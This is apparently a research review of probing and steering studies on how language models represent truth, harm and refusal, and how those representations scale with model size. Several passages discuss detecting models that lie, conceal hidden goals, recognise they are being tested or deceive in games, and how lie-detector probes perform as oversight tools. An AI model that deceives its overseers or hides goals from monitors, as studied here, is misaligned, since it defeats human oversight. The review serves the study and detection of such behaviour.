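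Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting the words models use to refuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm direction than about whether models represent a decision to decline.

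Measuring harm at the last token of an instruction may also pick up differences in how harmful and harmless instructions end. In the data for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. This difference could explain what the harm direction measured in 71 of the paper's 75 training runs.

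Matched prompts should largely avoid this problem. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) paired 100 harmful prompts with similar benign ones and translated them into six languages. They tested Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. At a middle layer, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those for the Indian languages. English and Tamil use different scripts, so a direction common to both is very unlikely to represent particular words. A probe identified the prompt's language 99.6% of the time at an early layer but only 40% at the middle layer, which suggests that the model had discarded much of the surface text by then. The harm and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

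### When wording gives the answer away

Most probes for harm have been trained on less carefully constructed data. A typical dataset combines malicious requests with ordinary ones from an unrelated source, such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two groups of requests differ in vocabulary, phrasing and format as well as harm.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such data for Gemma, Llama and Qwen assistants with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also usually scored above 95% on the training data, so it required hardly any understanding of harm.

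To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classed 63–92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers also rephrased the rewrites, the probes correctly classed 83–100% of them as harmless. Alarming words also led the probes to misclassify 40–80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

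These results show what the probes learned, but they don't establish that the models lack a representation of harm. Style and harm fitted the training labels about equally well, so the data didn't favour a probe for harm over one for style. Some of the failures on new datasets may also come from a badly placed threshold, since accuracy on a set of purely harmful prompts is the share that score above it. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can mislead for other reasons.

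Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, measured the AUROC for separating seven categories of harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. AUROC was already very high near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random. Truth probes scored close to chance in the equivalent test by Bao and colleagues. A random network cannot have learned about harm, but different words still produce different activations in it.

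Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts. Early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. When they instead used Wang and colleagues' rewrites to compare harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure, the untrained network scored near chance, and scores generally rose during training. Olmo therefore seems to learn to represent harm, but this only became clear with closely matched prompts.

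### Fifty-five categories and one benign set

A weak supervisor will rarely have labels for every kind of harm, so it matters whether models represent harm as one concept or many. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) trained separate probes for 55 categories, including racial hate, employment scams, weapons and tax planning, the last of which counts as harmful only under some content policies. Each probe learned from ten prompts in its category and ten harmless Alpaca prompts, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test set was a tenth of this data, or two prompts.

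Average test accuracy was about 0.90. For a harder test, the researchers combined the 55 probes into one classifier that labelled a prompt harmful if any probe did. They tested it on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing, although the middle layers did better than the first and last ones. This is a poor result given how little the two kinds of prompt have in common. The highest-scoring words for weapons also included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", which have no obvious connection to weapons, and the same three words appeared in the list for data theft.

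The 55 directions were nearly parallel. Shah and colleagues measured this using the effective rank, which is the smallest number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the total squared length of all 55. It was 1 at every layer except the second to last, and they concluded that harmfulness has one dominant direction.

They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes had an average accuracy of 0.87, although they should have failed if harm lay along a single direction. Harm may have several dimensions, or the Alpaca prompts may differ from the harmful ones in several unrelated ways. Ten prompts per category are too few to tell these explanations apart.

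A worked example shows how an effective rank of 1 can hide distinct categories. Suppose the direction for category k is

d_k = 3s + u_k

where s has length 1 and is common to all categories, and u_k has length 1, belongs to category k alone, and is at right angles to s and to every other category's own part. Each d_k has length √(3² + 1²) = √10. For any two categories j and k,

cosine = (d_j · d_k) / (√10 × √10) = 9/10 = 0.9

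The directions for fraud and weapons are then almost parallel, but a probe that compares their own parts can still tell fraud from weapons.

With 55 of these directions, the total squared length is 550. The first component accounts for 496 of it, or 90%, and the other 54 account for 1 each. The effective rank is therefore 1 with a threshold of 90% but 28 with a threshold of 95%. If the common part has length 5 instead of 3, and the 55 individual parts keep the same length, the cosine rises to 0.96 and the first component accounts for 96%. This gives an effective rank of 1 at the threshold Shah and colleagues used. Subtracting the average direction from all 55 would remove the common part and raise the effective rank from 1 to 52.

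The common part might not represent harm, either. All 55 probes used the same benign Alpaca prompts, so any peculiarity of those prompts can influence every direction. Suppose a model has three activations, which average (1, 0, 0) for fraud, (0, 1, 0) for weapons and (0, 0, 3) for the benign prompts. The fraud and weapons averages have a cosine of 0, but subtracting the benign average from each gives (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), whose cosine is 0.9. The common part here comes entirely from the benign prompts, and the third activation might only track how they are phrased.

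Shah and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the 55 directions and compared the groups with the dataset's broader headings, such as fraud or physical harm. The match was no better than chance. Llama may group harms differently from people, or the differences between categories may be mostly noise because each direction comes from so few prompts.

### What the categories do not share

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared requests for harmful content with requests that Gemma-2-9B reveal its own instructions, both of which the model declines. Measured against the same neutral questions, the directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine of only 0.25. To remove the influence of that shared neutral set, the paper also trained a classifier on the two kinds of request alone, and it separated them perfectly in cross-validation. Harmful requests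 scored +81 on average, requests for the model's instructions −78, and neutral questions about +3. A request to see a system prompt isn't harmful in the ordinary sense, so the result suggests that refusal covers more than harm, though the sample was small, with ten prompts of each kind for fitting.

Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 training prompts for each category in Olmo. The directions for drug offences, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were fairly similar, while the direction for privacy violations differed most from the others. Hate speech and discrimination were in between. The seven directions stayed distinct, even in the finished assistant, although privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm when post-training began. However, the researchers used Alpaca as the benign set for every category, and much of this pattern was already visible in the untrained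 network, so some of it must come from the wording of the prompts.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, gave each category its own harmless comparison. They built 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and one to grow heirloom tomatoes. The average difference within the pairs gave a harm direction v_c for each category. A further set of pairs from all the categories gave a general harm direction, g, scaled to length 1. The researchers then removed the general part:

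leftover = v_c − (v_c · g)g

In the worked example, this would leave u_k. Such a leftover could represent harm or only the topic, such as money or computers. To test this, Park and colleagues followed Zhao and colleagues in adding each leftover to harmless requests and asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The leftovers for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models tested judge many more requests harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

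So for some categories, part of what models represent as harmful lies outside the general harm direction. For others, such as fraud and malware, the part outside it seems to mostly represent topic. Adding most of these leftover parts to the activations also made activations at later layers more similar to the general harm direction, even though the added parts were at right angles to it.

A leftover's effect on judgments of harm did not always match its effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the leftover for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model decline only 1.0% of harmless requests. The leftover for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and made the model decline 7.1% of harmless requests. But the researchers kept only pairs in which the model declined the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their directions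 may mix harm with refusal.

A single category of harm can also be spread across multiple directions. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe with access to all of a Gemma model's activations detected self-harm content well, but no individual direction separated it strongly from other content.

### Refusal in several dimensions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argued that refusal depends on one direction, partly by showing that editing a model's activations can weaken refusal. Later researchers have found more than one such direction.

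In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that make a model more likely to refuse. A two-dimensional cone consists of all mixtures of two such directions with positive weights, where every mixture also makes refusal more likely. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

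They also found that directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them in non-linear ways. They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusing, though the researchers had optimised all the directions to produce the same responses.

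In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse more harmful requests and analysed how its activations changed. One dominant direction of change predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions, at right angles to it, responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. An ordinary probe for refusal had almost no similarity to any one of these directions but predicted refusal about as well, so the researchers think a single probe direction adds several features together.

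Pan and colleagues' method detects only what changes during training. They suggest that it may not have found the ability to recognise toxic content because the model already had it. If so, weak labels look more promising for harm than for refusal, since training would elicit the model's existing knowledge of harm but would have to teach it to refuse. They did not test this directly, and they started from an assistant that had already been through post-training.

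Some of the variety in refusal may be stylistic. Khindkar and Povarova summarise work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. The directions had similar effects on how often a model refused and differed mainly in how it phrased its refusals. Khindkar and Povarova found a related effect when they added the harmful-content direction to requests about Gemma's own instructions: Gemma still usually declined, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Whether a model's refusals depend on its representation of harm is a separate question about the premise of use.

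### Labels that cover only some kinds of harm

Suppose a supervisor can recognise fraud but not privacy violations. The fraud labels may still help with privacy, depending on how much the two harms have in common and whether the privacy examples are missing from the training data or mislabelled.

In a rough worked example, benign requests are at zero, fraud is at cs + u_f and privacy violations are at cs + u_p, where c is the length of the common part. A difference-of-means probe places its boundary halfway between the average scores of the two labelled groups. The table gives the average scores when c is 3 or 1, with equal numbers of each kind of request in the training data.

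| Common part | Privacy examples in training | Fraud score | Privacy score | Boundary | Typical privacy violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 10 | 9 | 5 | Classed as harmful |
| 3 | All labelled harmless | 5.5 | 4 | 3.75 | Classed as harmful |
| 1 | None | 2 | 1 | 1 | On the boundary |
| 1 | All labelled harmless | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Classed as harmless |

In the second row, the probe correctly labels an entire category that the supervisor gets wrong, because privacy violations resemble fraud more than they resemble benign requests. In the last row, the common part is too small, so the probe repeats the supervisor's mistake. Privacy was also the category furthest from general harm in Olmo. Fine-tuning is more complicated than averaging activations, but a student could plausibly extend labels from fraud to other crimes more easily than to privacy.

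A large common part helps only if it represents harm. If it represents the phrasing of malicious requests, a student trained on fraud labels may correctly flag weapons requests but also wrongly flag requests for bread recipes that are phrased the same way. The benign training examples therefore matter as much as the harmful ones. If they include harmless requests with the same phrasing and alarming words, wording no longer predicts the labels, but harm still does.

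Adding more detailed labels may not be an easy alternative. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes and language models classify sentences from models' written reasoning, and both did much worse as the categories became finer. Further training on labelled examples improved the results substantially, but a supervisor who cannot recognise a category cannot provide those examples.

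It also matters whether the supervisor labels requests as harmful or as ones the assistant should decline. A developer may want the assistant to decline both a request for a weapon and a request for its system prompt, so both would get the same "decline" label. Gemma represents the two requests quite differently, and a student trained on "decline" labels would have to learn what they have in common from the refusals.

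## How model size changes the separation of truth and harm

The weak-label argument is meant for models more capable than today's, so it matters whether models encode truth and harm more clearly as they grow. Clearer encoding could mean that probes become more accurate on the kinds of data they were trained on, that they transfer better to other kinds, or that truth or harm accounts for a larger share of the variation in the activations.

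A larger model can separate true from false statements more accurately even if truth accounts for a smaller share of the variance in its activations. Suppose a small model's activations along its truth direction average 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. A probe along this direction then has an AUROC of 0.92. If a larger model has the same averages but half the standard deviation, the AUROC rises to 0.998. But the larger model also represents many more features, so the total variance of its activations might be 100 instead of 20. Truth contributes a variance of 1 in both models, which is 5% of the total in the small model and 1% in the large one.

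### Accuracy on familiar data

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labels for each. Their datasets pair texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version ends in "United States Marine Corps". For harm, they had Claude match each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as pairing a question about printing counterfeit notes with one about printing stage money. Alarming vocabulary therefore helps these probes much less than it helped earlier ones.

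They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error for truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. The decline roughly follows a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion, and α sets how quickly the error falls. For truth in Qwen2.5, α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. Error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family.

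The table gives results for five of the six tasks in Qwen2.5. The errors come from the fitted power laws, and the label counts come from the measured curves.

| What the probe detects | α | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Labels for an error of 0.20 at 0.5B | Same at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.41 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 600 | 32 or fewer |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak | 0.21 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 430,000 | 540 |
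| False statement | 0.22 | 0.171 | 0.058 | 310,000 | 480 |
| False claim that the assistant agrees with | 0.41 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 5,200 | 280 |
| Violation of a policy clause | 0.16 | 0.145 | 0.064 | 200,000 | 1,100 |

As models get larger, the separation error falls fastest for plain harmful requests. Halving it takes a model about 5 times larger for these requests, 25 times larger for truth and 72 times larger for policy violations. Size helps less when the harmful request is inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply. The error for requests inside jailbreaks is about three times that for plain ones in the smallest model and eight times in the largest.

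On Gemma-4 models, α for policy violations was only 0.04, so doubling the model size lowered the error by less than 3%. This may be partly due to the labels, which come from a mix of human votes, lists of categories and model judgments. Wu and Wei think they are noisier than the other labels. If 5% of the test labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would have a measured error of 0.05.

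Part of the improvement on truth probably comes from larger models knowing more facts. A small model may have no information about where Bruce Darnell served, and a larger one would do better on such facts even if it encoded its judgments no more clearly. The fourth task in the table partly controls for this, because Wu and Wei used only facts that a half-billion-parameter Qwen assistant had judged correctly. The error still fell from about 0.15 to 0.02. Some of the small assistant's correct judgments were presumably lucky guesses, but knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Wu and Wei call the task sycophancy, though its labels depend only on whether the claim is false, not on whether the model abandoned its own answer to please the user.

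Larger models also needed fewer labels. The study describes the error after D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where B is a constant for each task and family. With no labels, the error is 0.5, which is guessing, and it approaches E(N) as labels accumulate. For truth, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway and the largest about 240. The probes for larger models have more weights to fit, which would normally require more labels, so this is fairly good evidence that larger models arrange the relevant information more conveniently. It doesn't show how well a probe learns from labels that are often wrong.

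How far the trend will continue is much less certain. Doubling a model's size reduced the error for truth by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3. If the fitted lines continued, an error of 0.01 would require about 600 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 and 250 trillion in Qwen2.5. The Qwen3.5 estimate is an extrapolation from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Fits over a narrow range of model sizes can also be unreliable. Fits to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, and the estimates settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

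### Transfer to unfamiliar statements

The idea that larger models develop a more general concept of truth comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but the truth direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, both comparisons shared a truth direction. Probes also transferred better to other datasets in the two larger models.

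Marks and Tegmark suggested that small models represent surface features of a text, while large ones also represent more abstract concepts. They tested three models from one family, which is not much evidence for this. As an exception to the pattern, a difference-of-means probe trained on statements about cities and their negations performed poorly in the largest model.

Bao and colleagues tested more models, but their comparison mixes size with other changes. Their probes transferred from affirmative to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also transferred on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than Llama-2-13B but a generation newer. This fits the researchers' view that general capability matters more than parameter count. The difference between five topics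 and six means little, since a single topic could cross the 0.5 threshold by a small margin.

Model size makes almost no difference to how well truth probes score on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues' probes scored 0.74 on both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models, and their scores on the assistant versions differed by only 0.03. Post-training lowered both scores by more than 0.1, so it made more difference than a nearly ninefold increase in size. The comparison isn't exact, because each model produced its own lies for the test.

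Results for prompted lies are more encouraging. Cooney tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The models came from many families, so differences in training could explain some of this trend. The trend also covers only models instructed or pressured to lie through a prompt, and the probes did much worse on models trained to conceal a belief.

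That failure may be due more to the probes than to model size. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more flexible probes on about 163,000 varied transcripts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one lying and the other honest, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. *Telling FIBS* also reports better results with larger models. However, its strongest probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, so this success does not show that the models encode lying linearly.

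Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied linear probes as an aid to a supervisor who often prefers a plausible lie to the truth. A probe flagged suspicious responses for a more reliable labeler to judge. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception by the trained models fell from 34% at one billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. These rates depend on the whole training procedure, including how well the models learned from the resulting preferences, so they don't show how much the probes themselves improved. False alarms could rise to impractical levels when the researchers trained the probe on a different dataset from the one used to train the model.

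### Prominence among other features

Accuracy and transfer do not show how much of the variation in a model's activations comes from truth. Marks and Tegmark looked at the two directions along which the activations varied most. In the 13-billion and 70-billion LLaMA-2 models, these directions separated true statements from false ones. In the smallest model, number comparisons grouped by surface features instead. This suggests that truth became more prominent in the larger models. But Marks and Tegmark chose statements that differed in little besides truth, so truth would account for far less of the variation in ordinary text.

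Bao and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between true and false statements to the variation within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked at the same middle layer across their topics. In Llama-2-7B, only statements about Spanish translations had a clear peak. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference probably comes from training. Neither study reports truth's share of the total variance across several model sizes, so it remains unclear whether that share rises with size.

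Probe accuracy cannot replace the missing measurement, because a probe can succeed without any one direction being prominent, as with the Gemma model in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. Other concepts also become easier to detect with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across four model families, linear probes found stronger signs in larger models that the model recognises it is being tested. If many concepts become easier to detect with scale, truth could do so too without becoming more prominent relative to other concepts.

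### The limited evidence on harm

For harm, the only good evidence of a trend is Wu and Wei's finding on familiar data. Researchers have measured transfer, the separation between categories, and the share of variance at too few sizes within a model family to show a trend. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) traces harm directions in four families, but every model has 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Olmo study and Shah and colleagues' study of 55 categories each used a single model of about that size.

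Harm probes can perform poorly even in large models. Wang and colleagues' probes relied on wording in models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harm probes in four model families on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. No one can say whether larger models would reduce these errors without a series of model sizes trained and tested in the same way.

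### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is surprising because larger models generally have more capacity to memorise labels, including wrong ones.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A supervisor labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two students each agree with 95% of the correct labels. The smaller student also agrees with 60% of the wrong labels, and the larger one with 40%. On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing with a wrong label means being right, so their accuracies are:

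- smaller student: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 78.5%
- larger student: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5%

The calculation also shows that, on such tasks, reduced copying is the same as higher student accuracy on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, so it is not independent evidence for the weak-label argument.

Larger students may copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes because they represent the correct answers more clearly, in which case the trend should continue. Or it may be because a small model's mistakes are an unnatural pattern for them to learn. In that case, the trend may not hold for human supervisors, whose behaviour Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent saliently.

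Truth and human judgment could both become clearer with scale while imitation becomes the greater danger. If the probe error for each followed a power law, with exponents α_t for truth and α_h for human judgment, then

error for truth / error for human judgment ∝ N^(α_h − α_t)

With α_t at 0.22 and α_h at 0.41, a tenfold increase in size would multiply this ratio by about 1.5. Both truth and human judgment would become easier to read, but human judgment would improve more. The value of 0.41 for human judgment is only an illustration, borrowed from the result for harmful requests, because Wu and Wei did not train a probe to predict what a human rater would say about a statement. Their closest task is policy violation, where some labels come from human votes. It improved more slowly than truth, which is mildly reassuring, though noise in the labels could be hiding a faster improvement.

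## Whether a decodable concept drives what the model does

Training safety traits from weak labels assumes that the trained model's behaviour depends on a concept such as truth or harm. Probes cannot establish this because they only read activations, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Pushing a large model's activations along one direction made it much more honest, but several assistants encode harm without reliably acting on it. A decodable concept therefore doesn't necessarily guide behaviour. In one of those assistants, though, post-training seems to have built most of the mechanism for refusing, so training, perhaps even on weak labels, may be able to make a model act on such a concept.

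### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can fit its training data by memorising the labels. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to tell 24 questions about politically sensitive topics in China from 24 matched controls. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so fitting a probe meant solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is possible for almost any set of labels. The probe classified all 48 prompts correctly, and from the early layers onward it also fit shuffled labels perfectly. On prompts outside the training data, accuracy was about 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 73–100% across eight models for probes trained on the true labels.

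In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed another check. If a probe identifies nouns and verbs, for example, its control task gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

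A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scores 93% on the control, its 95% on the real task means little. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. Selectivity is an imperfect measure because accuracy on the control task depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one.

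A selective probe can still detect a correlate, such as alarming words instead of harm. Even if the probe detects the right concept, the model may not use that concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its predictions. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

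In a more recent study by Frank, two models both encoded political sensitivity but behaved very differently. Probes detected it in topics they had not been trained on with 99% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 95% in GLM-4-9B. When Frank asked the models about politically sensitive topics in Chinese, human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen's answers as propaganda and 88% of GLM's as accurate.

### Erasing, steering and swapping

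Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model uses a concept. The first is erasure, which removes the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction. If the model depends on the concept, erasing its direction should change the model's behaviour more than erasing an unrelated direction does. However, erasure can remove more than the intended concept. When Frank erased the political-sensitivity direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped declining questions, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction apparently encoded factual knowledge as well as sensitivity.

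Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. It shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model normally relies on it. The direction that best detects a concept may be poor for steering. Suppose one activation is 1 for invented places and −1 for real ones, and another determines whether the model declines to answer. If nothing in the model connects the two, a probe on the first activation will distinguish invented places from real ones perfectly, but increasing that activation will not make the model decline.

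In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. A probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia" (AUROC 1.0). But adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups made the model fabricate more answers. A second detection direction, based on the words that open cautious answers, was nearly perpendicular to the direction that made the model decline (cosine 0.12).

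Rotating this second direction by 15° towards the refusal direction raises the cosine to about 0.37. The model then declined 60% of questions about made-up things that sound plausible, up from 13%, and only 1.8% of questions about real things. But the original cosine would not have predicted this increase. Galeone and colleagues found similarly low cosines for output format, which they could control easily.

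The third test swaps activations between two matched inputs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. If inserting the harmless request's activations while the model processes the harmful one makes it behave as if the request were harmless, those activations carried information that the model used. Swapping has an advantage over steering because it inserts values the model produces by itself, whereas strong steering can push activations outside their normal range.

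*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes swapping individual components in one direction to test whether they are necessary for the difference in behaviour, and in the other to test whether they are sufficient. In Qwen3-8B, the most promising of ten components accounted for only 1.1% of the difference in the model's predictions in the necessity test and 0.3% in the sufficiency test. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, disabling the most promising component left all 30 refusals in place, while changing 26 components reduced them to 18. A component can therefore have a measurable internal effect without changing what the model writes.

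### Steering towards truth and honesty

Ying and colleagues used steering to test whether truth directions affect an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised D by 0.05 on average, while the domain-general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the two answers start out equally likely, a rise of 0.05 gives the correct one 51.2% of their combined probability, and a fall of 0.07 gives it 48.3%.

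The domain-specific directions worked by making wrong answers less likely, with almost no effect on the probability of correct ones. They also did very little on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. Steering therefore mostly reinforced correct preferences the model already had.

Ying and colleagues suggest two reasons why the general direction did worse. The first is that it combines factual truth with sycophancy, which was irrelevant to these questions. Steering along the sycophancy direction alone did even worse. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of narrower directions, with only the narrower ones affecting the output. In the second case, a supervisor could use the general direction to monitor a model but could not assume that the model's answers depend on it.

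Steering for honesty has a larger effect than steering for truth. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, once when told to report truthfully and once when told to deflect. They then used logistic regression on the activations from these answers to find an honesty direction.

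The researchers then adjusted the model's activations along this direction, but only at tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. On the MASK benchmark, in which models face pressure to contradict their own beliefs, this raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and reduced the share of answers that were not honest by about 60%. A gentler version of the method raised the score to 75.5%.

The same honesty direction still worked on a Llama model that had become less honest after further training on risky financial data. It raised the model's score from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the 56.3% the model scored before that training.

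In Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. Some of the increase may have come from the impostors playing worse, because the steering also reduced Llama's general capabilities. A gentler version of the steering preserved these capabilities better and still raised the win rate to 80%.

These results are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues, who measured whether the model preferred correct answers to factual questions, not whether it reported what it believed. The two experiments also used different models, training examples and ways of applying the direction. Llama-3.3-70B evidently had accurate information that it was not reporting, and the honesty direction could make it report more of that information. But Herbster and colleagues obtained the direction by comparing honest and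 dishonest behaviour, and a supervisor who only labels statements as true or false would not provide that comparison.

The training examples told the model how to behave, so the direction might represent an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B told because the scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie overlap considerably but are not the same. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

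Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% accuracy on instructed deception, compared with 89% in the other direction. Steering generally worked better with the directions from instructed deception, which turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86% for the directions from spontaneous deception. Random directions did so for 35%, so a steering result without this control could be misleading. There were few fabrications, so these percentages are imprecise.

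Probes detected spontaneous deception well on the tokens of the response, but their accuracy was only 53% at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the most effective steering directions came from that last prompt token. Activations there may influence whether the model will deceive without yet showing whether it has decided to. In any case, a probe's failure at one token does not show that activations there have no effect on honesty.

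### What refusal depends on

The best evidence on whether models use their representations of harm comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Reblitz-Richardson examines whether an assistant draws on its general moral understanding when it refuses a request, or only on a narrower signal of harm. The study mainly uses OLMo-3-7B, the open model in which Maruyama and Pace traced harm directions during training.

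Reblitz-Richardson compared moral and neutral texts from three datasets to find three directions that form a moral subspace. After 1,000 training steps, the subspace's cosine with its final pretrained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The first stage of post-training rotated the subspace by about 40°, and later stages left it almost unchanged.

Refusal developed differently. The base model had a direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones at the token where an assistant starts its reply, but its cosine with the finished assistant's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is about twice the value expected from a matched random comparison, so the base model had a weak precursor of refusal. The precursor became more stable late in pretraining but did not move closer to the finished direction.

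The values 0.999 and 0.155 are not fully comparable, because the first is between stages of pretraining and the second is between a base model and an assistant. Across post-training, the moral subspace's cosine was 0.757. A base model has also had little training on chat template tokens, which could make its refusal direction look less relevant than it is. Still, 0.757 is far above 0.155, so post-training seems to have reused the moral subspace and built most of the refusal mechanism.

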